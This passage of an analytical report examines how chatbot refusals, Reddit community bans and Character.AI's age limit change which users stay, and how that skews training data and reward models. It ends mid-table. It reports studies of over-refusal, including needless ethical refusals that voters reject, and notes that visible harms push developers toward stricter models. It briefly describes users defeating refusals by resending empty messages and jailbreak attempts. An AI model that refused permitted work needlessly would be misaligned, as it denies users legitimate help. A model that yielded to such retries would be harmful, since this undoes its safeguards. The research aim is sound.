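RAW therefore measures whether people abandon a conversation, not whether they abandon the platform. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot in which a single failure to make progress came before about 45% of long-term abandonments. That makes a link between the two kinds of abandonment plausible, but those failures weren't safety refusals, and many customers who stayed presumably met them too. RAW's logs are also in English and come from sites that attract enthusiasts. Someone testing six models on a free demo may be less annoyed by a refusal than a paying customer would be, or may have less reason to persist.

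A developer with its own logs can avoid several of these problems cheaply. Labelling costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, or about $9 for 30,000 risky conversations, plus some computing time. Kireyev suggests repeating the measurement every quarter or so, because the users and their prompts change.

### People who try again

Only GPT-3.5-turbo had a positive estimate, with users 8.2 percentage points more likely to send another message after a refusal. If conversations were independent, the interval would be 6.0 to 10.3 points and the result would look reliable. But 76% of the conversations came from addresses that appeared more than once. When Kireyev accounted for this, the interval widened to between −5.9 and +22.2 points. A developer who skips this step could conclude from a few very active users that refusals keep people engaged.

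In 78% of the messages after a refusal that contained any text, users retried the refused request or escalated it. Another 41% of all messages after a refusal were empty, compared with at most 5.5% in every other sample. Sending an empty message makes the model draw a new reply, and a spot check found that it often then produced what it had just refused. When Kireyev compared only different users, the 8.2 points fell to 1.9, with zero well inside the interval. So the extra messages seem to have come largely from persistent people who treated a refusal as an obstacle.

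The 78% figure was the same across all 13 pairings, not just for GPT-3.5. Retrying is not in itself a sign of bad intent. People also repeat or refine their requests in about 83% of follow-ups to ordinary answers, and the novelist who asks for the cavalry charge again in milder terms is retrying. Jailbreak attempts and complaints better distinguish reactions to refusals from reactions to ordinary answers. Jailbreak attempts made up about 20% of follow-ups after a refusal and 6.5% after an answer, while complaints made up 8% after a refusal and 1% after an answer.

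This matters for the training data because the people who write again after a refusal are not a fair sample of those who met one. Suppose 100 people with sincere requests and 20 people probing for weaknesses all meet a refusal, and that 10% of the sincere group and 60% of the probers write again. The log then contains follow-ups from 10 sincere users and 12 probers. The probers were a sixth of the people refused, but they supply more than half of the reactions. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones.)

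A developer who trains on follow-up messages would then learn about refusals mainly from people trying to defeat them, and might reasonably conclude that refusals attract adversaries and should be firmer. The developer couldn't detect this problem from total re-engagement, because persistent users can keep the total steady while others leave. It would be better to count retries, jailbreak attempts, complaints and new topics separately, and to count users as well as messages.

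### Votes, ratings and complaints

Whether users keep chatting says little about their satisfaction, so votes are a useful second measure. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users see two models' replies to the same prompt and choose the better one or declare a tie. A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled replies separated refusals on ethical grounds from technical ones, such as a model saying it can't access live gold prices.

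Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16%, and ethical refusals 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons with ordinary replies. People evidently dislike being told that a request is improper more than being told that it is impossible, although the two kinds of refusal were also given to different prompts.

Many of those prompts seem to have been acceptable. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal, and the unflagged ones included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Voters rarely preferred the refusal, though they did so somewhat more often for flagged prompts (11%) than for unflagged ones (7%). For violent prompts, which matter most to the novelist, Pasch gives a win rate of 5%, but the win, loss and tie rates are identical to those for sexual prompts, which may be a copying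 error.

The penalty for refusing may look so much more severe in Arena votes than in Kireyev's logs because Arena users have a rival model's answer on the same screen, so rejecting a refusal takes no effort. On an ordinary platform, users would have to leave and find an alternative themselves.

Short refusals did worse than long ones in both studies. Pasch found that an ethical refusal one standard deviation longer than average had a win rate about 9 points higher. For the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo, Kireyev estimated a loss of 16.6 points after short refusals and 9.6 after long ones, though the intervals overlap. The difference may come from something that accompanies length, such as an explanation or an offer of help, and Arena voters are known to favour long replies in general.

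Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, varied the style of refusal directly. They recruited 480 people in the United States and collected 3,840 ratings. Each participant read a neutral request together with an assigned motive. A request for classic jokes, for example, might be for a coffee-table book or for material to turn against a particular group. The participant then saw one of five kinds of reply:

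- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a redirection to a safer topic
- partial compliance, which gives general information but leaves out anything specific enough to act on
- full compliance

Participants liked full compliance best, even when their assigned motive was malicious, and partial compliance second. Partial compliance lowered every positive measure, including willingness to use the chatbot again, by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. An earlier pair of experiments, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (2024), had similar results. Participants found brief, unexplained denials the most frustrating and generally appreciated denials that redirected them.

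These participants were imagining a need, and the researchers couldn't check how well they kept to their roles. Someone paid to pretend to want a joke has less at stake than a novelist with a chapter due. Asking people whether they would return is also a much weaker measure than observing whether they do.

Partial compliance also creates a measurement problem. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that appears cooperative and contains no statement of refusal. A novelist who asks for a battle scene and gets two vague paragraphs about the horrors of war may conclude that the model writes badly. In the logs, this would look like a dissatisfied user and a poor answer, not a refusal. Refusal judges already have trouble classifying such cases. Of the GPT-4o-mini replies to general traffic that Kireyev's main judge had called refusals, WildGuard classed 82% as compliant. A developer that switches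 to softer refusals should therefore label partial answers separately. Otherwise its refusal rate will appear to fall while users still don't get what they asked for.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied the feedback users give in passing, such as rewording a request, correcting a mistake or asking for more detail. They found that refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and that the share was much the same whether the user's next message was positive, negative or neither. They concluded that negative feedback mostly follows poor answers rather than refusals.

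Each refusal could have a large effect on re-engagement even if few users complain and the platform's average barely changes. Users who quit after a refusal leave no complaint, and refusals are rare overall and concentrated on a few people. If each refusal lowers re-engagement by 10 points and 1% of all replies are refusals, the platform's average falls by 0.1 points, which nobody would notice. For a writer who meets a refusal on 30% of requests, the average falls by 3 points.

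The share of refusals is uncertain. Kireyev's judge labelled 2% to 6% of replies in general WildChat traffic as refusals, depending on the model, and 6% to 22% for the LMSYS models with a published figure. Liu and colleagues found refusals by grouping replies with similar embeddings, which may catch only the standard phrasings, whereas Kireyev also counted replies that declined for lack of ability. Liu and colleagues' automatic detector also found only about 36% of the messages containing feedback in conversations they had labelled fully by hand. Poor answers probably cause most complaints, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

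One of their observations closely fits the GPT-3.5 case. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and inspection showed that users were often praising the model for not refusing an improper request. Some LMSYS users were encouraging a jailbreak that had begun to work. Persistent users can therefore supply praise as well as retries.

### Whether people change what they ask over months

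Users who stay after a refusal may also gradually stop asking for what the model refuses. Detecting this would require following the same people for months, and the public logs are poorly suited to that. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), nearly 95% of WildChat's 2.6 million users have a single conversation and around 99% have fewer than ten. Each "user" is an anonymized IP address, so someone who changes networks looks like one person leaving and another arriving.

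Two studies from 2026 nevertheless followed the users who came back. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examined about 140,000 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users, separating what people asked for from how they phrased it. After about five conversations, the typical regular user had two to four ways of phrasing a request and seldom added more. But regular users kept making new types of request, adding roughly two for every three conversations, with no sign of slowing down.

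That is mild evidence against a general retreat into a few safe subjects, but it doesn't rule out self-censorship on particular topics. A writer could stop asking for violent scenes and start asking for recipes, cover letters and travel plans, and the number of request types would still rise.

Zhu and colleagues also found that people who varied their phrasing more in their first few conversations stayed longer. The study can't establish cause, so it doesn't show that encouraging experimentation would keep users longer. Refusals could affect the pattern in either direction, since a refused user might try other wordings, which adds variety, or give up, which shortens the stay. The analysis also excluded anyone with three or fewer conversations, so it omits the departures that matter most here, those of people who met a refusal on their first day and never returned.

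Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had better records, from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Over those months, simple factual lookups fell from 62% of tasks to 49% across the platform, and requests to generate text rose from 6% to nearly 12%. Individual users barely changed. Most of the shift was a composition effect, caused by new users who behaved differently from the start.

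If violent fiction becomes less common after a safety intervention, the Copilot results suggest first checking whether the mix of users has changed, since people's habits seem so stable. The results are also a reason not to treat WildChat as a substitute for an ordinary consumer platform. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users, and that many of its later conversations looked like automated jobs.

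Between the first and last quarters of Copilot users' time on the platform, the number of different purposes and subjects they used it for fell by about 10% to 30%. They may have learned to avoid refusals, or they may have found the few things they liked using the chatbot for. Neither study recorded refusals, so stable or narrowing habits are not evidence that refusals made people censor themselves. The categories are also too broad to settle the question, because a novelist who moved from battle scenes to place names could stay under creative writing throughout.

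A developer could use its own logs to extend Kireyev's comparison beyond a single conversation. It would take each user's first risky prompt and compare users who happened to be refused with users who happened to get an answer to a nearly identical prompt. Over the next month or two, it would record whether each user came back and what share of their requests were about the same topic. Users should stay in their original group whatever replies they get later, because later refusals depend on what they choose to ask.

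Such a study would need a fairly large platform. If 30% of users normally return within a month and a refusal lowers this to 27%, the developer would need about 3,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the groups are imperfectly matched. The study should report both the return rate and what returning users ask about, because requests on a topic could fall when the people who ask about it leave, even if those who stay don't change what they ask.

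## Measuring who leaves after bans, closures and age limits

Bans, closures and age limits are easier to study than refusals in one respect, because each starts on a known date. A developer can compare what users did before and after that date. But some of the users who leave after a closure would have left anyway.

Suppose a chatbot company ends violent role play on 1 March and wants to know how many novelists it lost. It would list everyone who regularly wrote violent fiction before that date and find a comparison group that the closure doesn't affect, such as people who write romances about as often. It would then decide what counts as leaving, such as sending no messages for three months, and apply the same rule to both groups for long enough to distinguish users who left from those who took a break. Finally, it would compare how those who left and those who stayed had behaved before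 1 March.

If 20% of the violent-fiction writers and 8% of the romance writers leave, the estimated effect is 12 percentage points. For something the company can measure both before and after the closure, such as messages per week, it would subtract the comparison group's change from the affected group's change. This method is called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{affected}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{comparison}}$$

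The method works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the closure, which the company can partly check by plotting both groups over the preceding months. The closure must also not affect the comparison group. If romance writers take it as a sign of what is coming and leave too, the estimate will be too small.

The measured effect of a ban can depend heavily on the comparison group. Thomas, Riehm and colleagues (2021), in *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events*, studied eight bans on Reddit, a discussion site made up of communities called subreddits. They matched each affected user with one person active in similar communities and another active in r/AskReddit, a large general forum, based on account age, reputation score and number of posts. After Reddit banned r/Physical_Removal, its users' activity fell by 7.5 posts and comments a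 week relative to the matched users from similar communities, and by 17.2 relative to those from r/AskReddit. A developer should therefore try at least two comparison groups and report the result for each.

Measuring from an intervention's official date may also start too late, because people react to announcements and companies often phase in changes. The "before" period should end before the first announcement or restriction.

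Account bans need a different comparison, because the company itself removes the people it bans. It could follow people whose bans it overturned on appeal and compare them with similar users it never banned. This would tend to understate how many wrongly banned users never come back, because people who appeal are probably keener on the service than those who don't.

### Who left after Reddit's Great Ban

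In June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 communities for promoting hate, in what became known as the Great Ban. Members kept their accounts, so this was more like closing a chatbot feature than banning its users.

*The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 17,000 people from 15 of the most popular closed communities, including r/The_Donald and r/ChapoTrapHouse. Each had commented in at least one of the communities every month from December 2019 to March 2020. The data cover 16 million comments, from seven months before the ban to seven months after it. Since nobody could post in the closed communities after the ban, the study compared what people wrote elsewhere on Reddit in the two periods.

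Of the 16,540 people who had written elsewhere on Reddit before the ban, 2,577 (15.6%) wrote nothing in the seven months after it. These figures leave out 288 regulars who had posted only in the closed communities and presumably had the least reason to stay. If all of them left, the share would be 17.0%.

The 2024 study had no comparison group. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) added a comparison group of about 17,000 users of r/AskReddit, r/worldnews and r/politics. For the toxicity scores in the table, software rated each comment from 0 to 1, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each user.

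| | Affected users | Comparison users |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing in the seven months after the ban | 15.6% | 1.8% |
| Comments after the ban, as a share of comments before | 68% | 72% |
| Toxicity before the ban, people who left | 0.167 | 0.145 |
| Toxicity before the ban, people who stayed | 0.147 | 0.120 |
| Toxicity after the ban, people who stayed | 0.141 | 0.119 |

The difference in departures suggests that the ban caused about 14 of the 15.6 percentage points. That may be somewhat too high, because the comparison users were more active and less active people are more likely to leave. Before the ban, the comparison users had written about 1,090 comments each outside the communities used to select them, against about 500 for the affected users. However, Tessa, Cima and colleagues (2024, *Beyond Trial-and-Error*) divided the affected users into fifths by activity and found that about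 11% left even in the most active fifth, compared with 24% in the least active.

The volume of comments fell by 32% among the affected users, but it also fell by 28% in the comparison group. The researchers had chosen people who were active before the ban, and people chosen when they are especially active tend to be less active later. Looking only at the affected users would therefore have been far more misleading for this measure.

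The ban greatly increased the number of people leaving, but there is little sign that it widened the difference in toxicity between those who left and those who stayed. Those who left had been more toxic by 0.020, but the gap in the comparison group was slightly larger, at 0.025. More toxic people seem to leave Reddit at a higher rate even without a ban.

### Why the estimates differ

The 2024 study found that toxicity fell by 6.6% among those who stayed, and the 2025 study found a fall of 4.1%. The comparison group's toxicity hardly changed, so subtracting its change accounts for little of the difference between the two figures.

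Most of the gap comes from the choice of average. The first study used the median score, which fell from 0.137 to 0.128, while the second used the mean, which fell from 0.147 to 0.141. A few users became much more toxic, which raises the mean but barely affects the median. The median is better for describing what happened to the typical user, while the mean is more useful for estimating the total amount of toxic material entering a dataset, preferably weighted by how much each person writes.

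Both studies also found that about 5% of those who stayed became much more toxic, with their scores rising by more than 0.1. The 2024 study calls this a rise of more than 70% from their previous level, but it divides 0.1 by the median for the whole group, not by each person's starting score. For someone who began at 0.3, an increase of 0.1 is a rise of only about 33%.

Some of these increases are probably noise, since one angry week can dominate the score of someone who writes little. But the ban probably did provoke some people, because the spread of scores grew more among affected users than in the comparison group, and the 2025 study found the same pattern among people with steady, substantial activity.

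The results for individual communities are less reliable. The 2025 study reports a fall in toxicity for all 15, but its own averages show no change for r/The_Donald and increases for three others.

Attrition was higher after the Great Ban than after most earlier bans. Thomas and colleagues studied eight earlier bans, from 2015 to 2018, and eight outside events, such as elections and a football team's move to another city. They found that attrition was almost always below 10%. Reddit typically lost about 4% to 10% of the affected users after a ban and fewer, on average, after an outside event.

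The studies differ in whom they counted as active and how long they waited before measuring departures, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The Great Ban also closed many communities at once, leaving people with fewer places to go on Reddit. Thomas and colleagues found no significant attrition after the ban on r/GunsForSale, which they suggest was because other gun communities stayed open. Similarly, a novelist who can no longer role-play a battle with a chatbot might stay if it still helped edit battle scenes.

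How researchers define leaving can matter as much as which ban they study. In the Great Ban data, Tessa and colleagues found that 14.9% of people had left when they counted only those who wrote nothing for the full seven months. The figure rose to 26.9% when they counted everyone who was silent for the last three months, whether or not they had posted in the first four. The second definition includes people who stayed to complain or drifted away slowly, but also some who were only taking a break. Without the same count for a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of the additional departures the ban caused.

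The 14.9% is below the original 15.6% because Tessa and colleagues first removed 297 outliers, most of them people who had hardly posted. Subtracting their count of leavers from the original one implies that 149 of the 297 had left. Removing nearly inactive accounts is routine data cleaning, but in a study of attrition it can exclude many of the users who left.

### Separating departures from changed behaviour

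Average toxicity can fall after an intervention because toxic people left or because the remaining people became milder. To distinguish these effects, a developer needs the average toxicity of the people who left, measured before the intervention, and of those who stayed, measured before and after it.

In an invented example, a platform has 100 users. Before the intervention, the 15 who will leave average 0.40 on toxicity and the 85 who will stay average 0.20, so the overall average is 0.23. Afterwards, the 85 average 0.19, and the platform's average has fallen by 0.04. If the 15 had left and nobody else had changed, the average would have fallen from 0.23 to 0.20, so 0.03 of the drop is a composition effect. The remaining 0.01 is a behaviour effect. In general:

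$$\text{total fall} = \underbrace{p\,(L - S_0)}_{\text{composition}} + \underbrace{(S_0 - S_1)}_{\text{behaviour}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of users who leave, $L$ is the leavers' average before the intervention, and $S_0$ and $S_1$ are the stayers' averages before and after it. With the invented numbers, the composition effect is 0.15 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.03.

In the Great Ban figures, the 15.6% who left had been only 0.020 more toxic than the rest, so their departure lowered the average by about 0.003. The scores of those who stayed fell by about 0.006. Roughly a third of the total fall was therefore a composition effect, compared with three-quarters in the invented example. These figures don't show how much of the change the ban caused, so a developer should make the same calculation for a comparison group and subtract its results.

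A model trains on conversations, so weighting people by how much they write is also useful. If each of the 15 people who left in the invented example had written twice as much as each person who stayed, the average over messages would have started at 0.25 instead of 0.23, and their departure would have lowered it by 0.05.

New users add a third term. The Reddit studies follow a fixed group of people, but a chatbot's next dataset will include people who joined after the intervention. If 15 newcomers averaging 0.12 replaced the leavers, the platform's average would fall further, from 0.19 to about 0.18, with no change in existing users. The intervention may also affect who joins, since people who want violent fiction may no longer sign up.

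### Predicting who will leave

If a developer could predict which users would leave after an intervention, it could ask them beforehand what they need or, where their consent allows it, save a sample of their requests. Tessa and colleagues tested whether departures could be predicted from 142 measures of users' activity, toxicity, writing style and relations with other users before the Great Ban. Activity was the most informative and writing style the least.

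The best model classified 91.4% of users correctly when leaving meant seven months of total silence, but predicting that everyone would stay would have been right about 85% of the time, because only 14.9% left. The results for leavers are more useful. Another model that performed about as well found 72% of them, and 63% of the people it flagged did leave. These figures may be optimistic, because the model did noticeably worse on leavers in repeated tests on the training data.

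A model may also fail on a community outside its training data. When Tessa and colleagues trained a model on 14 communities and tested it on the fifteenth, its score for identifying leavers ranged from 0 (it correctly identified none) to 0.85 out of 1. Data from one closure may therefore not predict who will leave after another.

Thomas and colleagues had more modest results with a model that used only the number of posts each person had made in each community. Given one randomly chosen person who left and one who stayed, the model assigned the higher risk of leaving to the person who left 62% to 81% of the time, depending on the ban. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model is accurate enough to help decide which groups to survey, but not to assume that any one person will leave.

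### People who stay but use the platform less

Counting departures misses people who keep their accounts but use them less. An experiment in India gives the best evidence of this because the researcher assigned people at random instead of searching for a comparison group.

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with a video and image platform similar to TikTok that had about 200 million users. From February 2023 the platform replaced personalised recommendations with randomly chosen posts for about 2 million people, while about 6 million others kept the normal feed. The main analysis covers 231,814 active users who read Hindi. Kalra classed posts as "toxic" if separate software scored them as likely to drive people out of a discussion, and focused on posts attacking India's Muslim minority.

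In the first month, people with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts, but they also spent 35% less time on the platform and viewed 14% fewer posts. The fifth of users whose feeds had been most toxic viewed 23% fewer posts in total. Users whose feeds had been least toxic did not cut back, even though the experiment changed their feeds more than it changed the feeds of users in the middle.

The number of logins fell by about the same amount in all these groups. The people most exposed to toxic posts therefore mainly used the platform less, and relatively few left altogether. In a later survey of more than 8,000 users, they also reported spending more time on other platforms. A chatbot company would also want to know which other models its users had moved to. Kalra checked how much the main results could have been distorted by missing data from users who left, and found that the possible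 distortion was small.

A drop of this kind can change a training set even if no one leaves. If two groups supply equal amounts of data and one cuts its use by 23%, that group's share falls from 50% to 43.5%. A developer should therefore count messages and ratings per person as well as active accounts.

The experiment made every kind of post harder to find, including religious and romantic ones, so it was not a safety intervention in the usual sense. Some people may have cut back because the feed had become boring, not because they missed the toxic posts, and the survey can't fully separate the two explanations. Those who remained also shared a higher proportion of the toxic posts they saw, so the number of toxic posts shared fell by only 20%. If a chatbot restricted violent fiction in some formats, its remaining writers might likewise use the other formats more.

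### How departures can look like a change of opinion

People who post once and never return can make a forum's opinions appear to shift. Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026), in *Brexit Means Brexit*, studied about 872,000 posts and comments on Reddit's Brexit forum between November 2015 and February 2021. They divided these years into 27 periods separated by political events and found that 70.5% of users appeared in only one period. Longer periods would give a lower figure, but turnover would still be high.

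People who left seemed to hold slightly stronger views than those who stayed. This was largely an artefact of the measurement, which rated each person by the balance of their comments. Someone who wrote only one comment, and a partisan one, got the most extreme score possible, and most people who posted only once never returned. When Rizoiu and colleagues compared users with similar levels of activity, strength of opinion made almost no difference to whether they returned, while a typical increase in activity doubled the odds of returning.

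About 54% of the returning users took a side, compared with 42% of all active users, but the returning users' views were less extreme on average. An analyst who compared all users in an early period with only the returning users in a later one could conclude that the forum had become both more partisan and less extreme, even if nobody had changed their mind.

Chatbot ratings have the same weakness. A user who sends one request, gets a refusal and presses thumbs-down has an approval rate of 0%, while a regular user with occasional refusals might have 85%. The one-time user would look unusually hostile, although the difference may only be that the regular user rated more replies. Developers should compare leavers with stayers who had written and rated about as much, and repeat the comparison with several definitions of leaving. On the Brexit forum, 28% of people who missed one period came back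 in a later one.

### Character.AI's age limit

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would close open-ended chat to under-18s, and did so on 25 November. In the meantime, it planned to limit teenagers to two hours of chat a day at first and then to less (Fortune, 2025). Teenagers would still be able to make videos, stories and streams, so they could stop supplying conversations and still count as monthly users. Çelebi (2025), in *Character.AI is closing the door on under-18 users*, reported that the age checks combined the company's own tool with outside services such as Persona.

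The company said it had about 20 million monthly users at the time, about 10% of them under 18. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* that the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and that its chief executive put monthly users at about 12 million in a sworn declaration.

Even if every known minor had left because of the age limit, that would explain only 2 million (10% of 20 million) of the apparent loss of 8 million users. It is also uncertain whether so many people left. It is unclear from the declaration whether the company counted the 12 million before or after it removed teenagers' access to chat, and the two totals may rest on different definitions of a user.

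Some of the missing users may have been minors who had claimed to be adults. In October 2026 the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia warned the bankruptcy court that the company might have recorded minors as adults, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. The attorneys general cited 2.1 million US accounts with a declared age under 18. This figure can't be compared directly with the 2 million monthly users, because it covers only the US and may include inactive accounts. The states also want to stop any buyer from training on chats beyond what users agreed to, so a future developer might be unable to use even the conversations of people who stayed.

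Adults may have left for several reasons. Some may have disliked the age checks, which would be an effect of the age limit, but the company had also introduced advertising in mid-2025. Disney had demanded the removal of all its characters, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint, and people who talked mainly to those characters would have had less reason to stay. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reports that the closure came amid lawsuits and pressure from lawmakers, and bad publicity could have put people off even without an age limit.

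In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company attributed its difficulties to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and did not single out the age limit. Its monthly advertising sales rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to about $2.5 million in August 2026, but this doesn't show that its audience grew, because a company can earn more from a shrinking audience by showing each user more advertisements.

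Character.AI's own logs would allow a much better analysis. The company deliberately removed identified minors from open-ended chat, so the main uncertainty is what happened to adults. It could compare adults it asked to prove their age with similar adults it didn't ask, using their activity before 29 October as the baseline. It could also estimate the effect of losing Disney characters by comparing people who had talked to them often with people who preferred other characters. Both comparisons would need a consistent definition of an active user, which the public figures lack.

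Services that estimate age from behaviour, as ChatGPT does, offer another natural comparison. If the software restricts everyone whose score falls on one side of a cut-off, adults just above and just below it should be very similar, except that only one group loses features. A developer could compare how many adults in each group are still active three months later. It would have to use the score from the day of the decision, because the restriction will change how people use the service, which will affect their later scores. The result would apply only to adults who are hard to classify, but these are the adults the software is most likely to restrict by mistake.

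Unlike most bans, an age limit stops applying once a user is old enough. Someone who was 17 when Character.AI closed its chats to minors could have been eligible again within a year. A three-month study would count this person as lost, so developers should check whether users return after turning 18.

### From communities to private conversations

The method used to study Reddit can be applied to chatbots more readily than the resulting numbers. When Reddit closed a community, its members lost a place to discuss a subject, an audience and perhaps friends. A novelist who loses a chatbot's help with battle scenes can switch to another tool without persuading anyone else to move, which might make leaving a chatbot easier. But people often use a chatbot for many unrelated tasks, and the novelist may stay for help with cover letters and recipes. Companion services are probably somewhere in between,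 because a user may be attached to a particular character.

Kalra's experiment is closer to private use, since people on that platform mostly watched posts and seldom followed one another. Their reaction suggests that people who discuss sensitive topics with a chatbot may use it less without leaving. But the 23% figure came from changing a whole feed, so it shouldn't serve as a forecast for a chatbot.

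Chatbot companies can measure activity more completely than the Reddit studies could. Those studies recorded what people posted but not what they read, so some of the "leavers" may have kept reading every day. Using a chatbot normally means sending it something, which leaves a record. But many people use chatbots irregularly, and a novelist may stop for months between drafts. Before an intervention, a developer should measure how long its users normally go between visits, then set the cutoff for counting someone as gone at a length of inactivity that few returning users exceed.

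Toxicity scores are also a poor way to describe the users a chatbot loses. A toxic comment in a public argument usually targets someone, but in private fiction the same score may reflect a villain's threats or a description of a wound. A developer relying on these scores might welcome the departure of users who were mostly novelists. It would be better to compare the users who left with those who stayed by what they asked for, how often the chatbot refused, and whether human reviewers judged a sample of their requests acceptable.

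The range of results can still help in planning a study. If 5% of users normally leave within three months and a closure raises this to 20%, a developer needs about 75 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the closure raises it to 8%, more in line with the earlier Reddit bans, the developer needs about 1,060 per group.

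## What a changed user base does to the next model

When some users leave after a company introduces a safety intervention, the company trains its next model on the data it still has. The changed user base can affect that model in four ways. The model gets less practice on subjects that people have stopped raising. The company never finds out how the refused requests would have turned out. The people who stay may rate replies differently from those who left. And the company's measurements may improve only because dissatisfied people are gone, which makes the other problems harder to notice.

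### Missing prompts

On the invented platform with 1,000 users, sensitive-topic users made up 10% of the platform but ended up supplying only 3.6% of the training data. If the company draws 100,000 prompts from that data for reinforcement learning, about 3,600 will come from these users instead of 10,000. That may do little damage, because each extra prompt on a subject usually teaches the model less than the one before. The bigger risk is to narrow subjects. If the only four people who ask for medieval sieges leave, the chatbot gets no practice on sieges, and the loss is too small to show up in any average.

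Reinforcement learning changes a chatbot through the replies it writes during training. If none of the prompts concern sieges, its behaviour on sieges will change only as a side effect of training on other subjects. Its knowledge of sieges, which comes from pretraining, will remain. But it could learn a habit that is rewarded on other subjects, such as softening bad news, and apply it when describing the sack of a city.

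*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) gives some evidence from a simulation that lopsided training data can harm skills the data don't cover. It tested small language models that worked by day and trained each night on a selection of the day's attempts. In one experiment, the models handled simulated customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. They learned only from conversations in which they had truly succeeded, so every lesson was correct. About three-quarters of the lessons came from the airline, where the models succeeded more often, even though the shop had more than twice as many practice tasks.

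After 30 days the larger model's success rate had risen from 28% to 35% on airline tasks and fallen from 11% to 6% on shop tasks. On telephone support, which it was never trained on, the rate fell from 32% to 10%. The airline and shop changes could be noise, because the tests were short and there were only three runs. The fall in telephone support is less likely to be noise, since it occurred in all six runs across two sizes of model, but there was no comparison run without training. These models were also tiny and trained every night for a month, so a large chatbot trained on a broad mix of data should be less prone to such losses.

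### Missing outcomes

When a model refuses a request, the logs contain the prompt but no answer, so the company can't tell whether an answer would have pleased the user or done harm. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which outcomes are observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail. A court may want to predict which defendants would commit another crime or miss their trial, but only those released have the chance to do either. Lending has the same problem, since a bank never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

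The usual mistake is to assume that the observed cases represent the unobserved ones. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research on credit models in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented the models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the difficulty to evaluating a new system with data from the decision system that people are trying to improve.

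An invented example shows how little the logs can establish. A chatbot receives 1,000 borderline requests, answers 400 and refuses 600. Reviewers judge four of the answers harmful, which is 1% of those given. The share of harmful answers if the chatbot had answered everything would be:

$$P(\text{harm}) = 0.4 \times 0.01 + 0.6 \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{refused})$$

The last term is unknown. The total could be anywhere from 0.4%, if none of the refused requests would have led to a harmful answer, to 60.4%, if all of them would have. The logs don't narrow this range. The model presumably refused these requests because they looked worse than the ones it answered, which is a reason not to assume that the two groups were alike.

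Harmful answers are also much easier to see than needless refusals. A harmful answer can lead to a complaint, a news story or a lawsuit, while a needless refusal leads at most to an annoyed message, or to nothing if the user leaves. A company that corrects only the mistakes it can see will therefore tend to make its model stricter, even if needless refusals are more common.

A court normally finds out if a released defendant misses trial, but a chatbot company rarely learns what a user did with an answer, so it has to rely on reviewers who judge the text. Because reviewers need only the text, the company can privately generate an answer the chatbot refused to give and ask them to assess it, an option no judge has. The reviewers could then say whether a refused battle scene was acceptable, but not whether the novelist who requested it would have liked it.

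Weighting often doesn't help here. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for sample selection often fail on selective labels, even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. Weighting needs overlap, which is missing if a model always refuses a certain kind of request. Inconsistent decisions are more informative. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a case with no outcome under one decision-maker might have had one under another. Similarly, one model may answer what another refuses. Even a single model can supply some of this variation, as GPT-4-Turbo did with the *Encanto* request.

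A chatbot's refusals can also change who uses it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses the case where a deployed model both determines which outcomes are observed and changes the population it encounters next. If a chatbot refuses to write battle scenes this month, it gets no ratings of battle scenes now and probably fewer requests for them next month.

### Changed ratings

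A change in who votes can change the next model even if no user's preferences change. In another invented example, users compare one refusal with one answer to the same prompt. One group prefers the refusal 60% of the time, and a second group, which includes the novelist, prefers it 20% of the time. When the groups cast equal numbers of votes, the refusal wins 40% of them. If members of the second group leave until the first group casts 80% of the votes, the refusal wins 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%.

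The Bradley–Terry formula turns a share of votes $p$ into a difference in scores:

$$r_{\text{refusal}} - r_{\text{answer}} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The difference moves from about −0.41 to +0.08, so the reward model now prefers the refusal.

How much this affects the chatbot depends on the reinforcement learning. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its starting point, with a strength often written $\beta$. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of a refusal by $e^{(r_{\text{refusal}} - r_{\text{answer}})/\beta}$. The last column of the table assumes that a refusal and an answer are the only possible replies, that the chatbot initially gives each half the time, and that $\beta$ is 0.1.

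| Share of the second group that has left | Votes for the refusal | Score difference | How often the trained chatbot refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |
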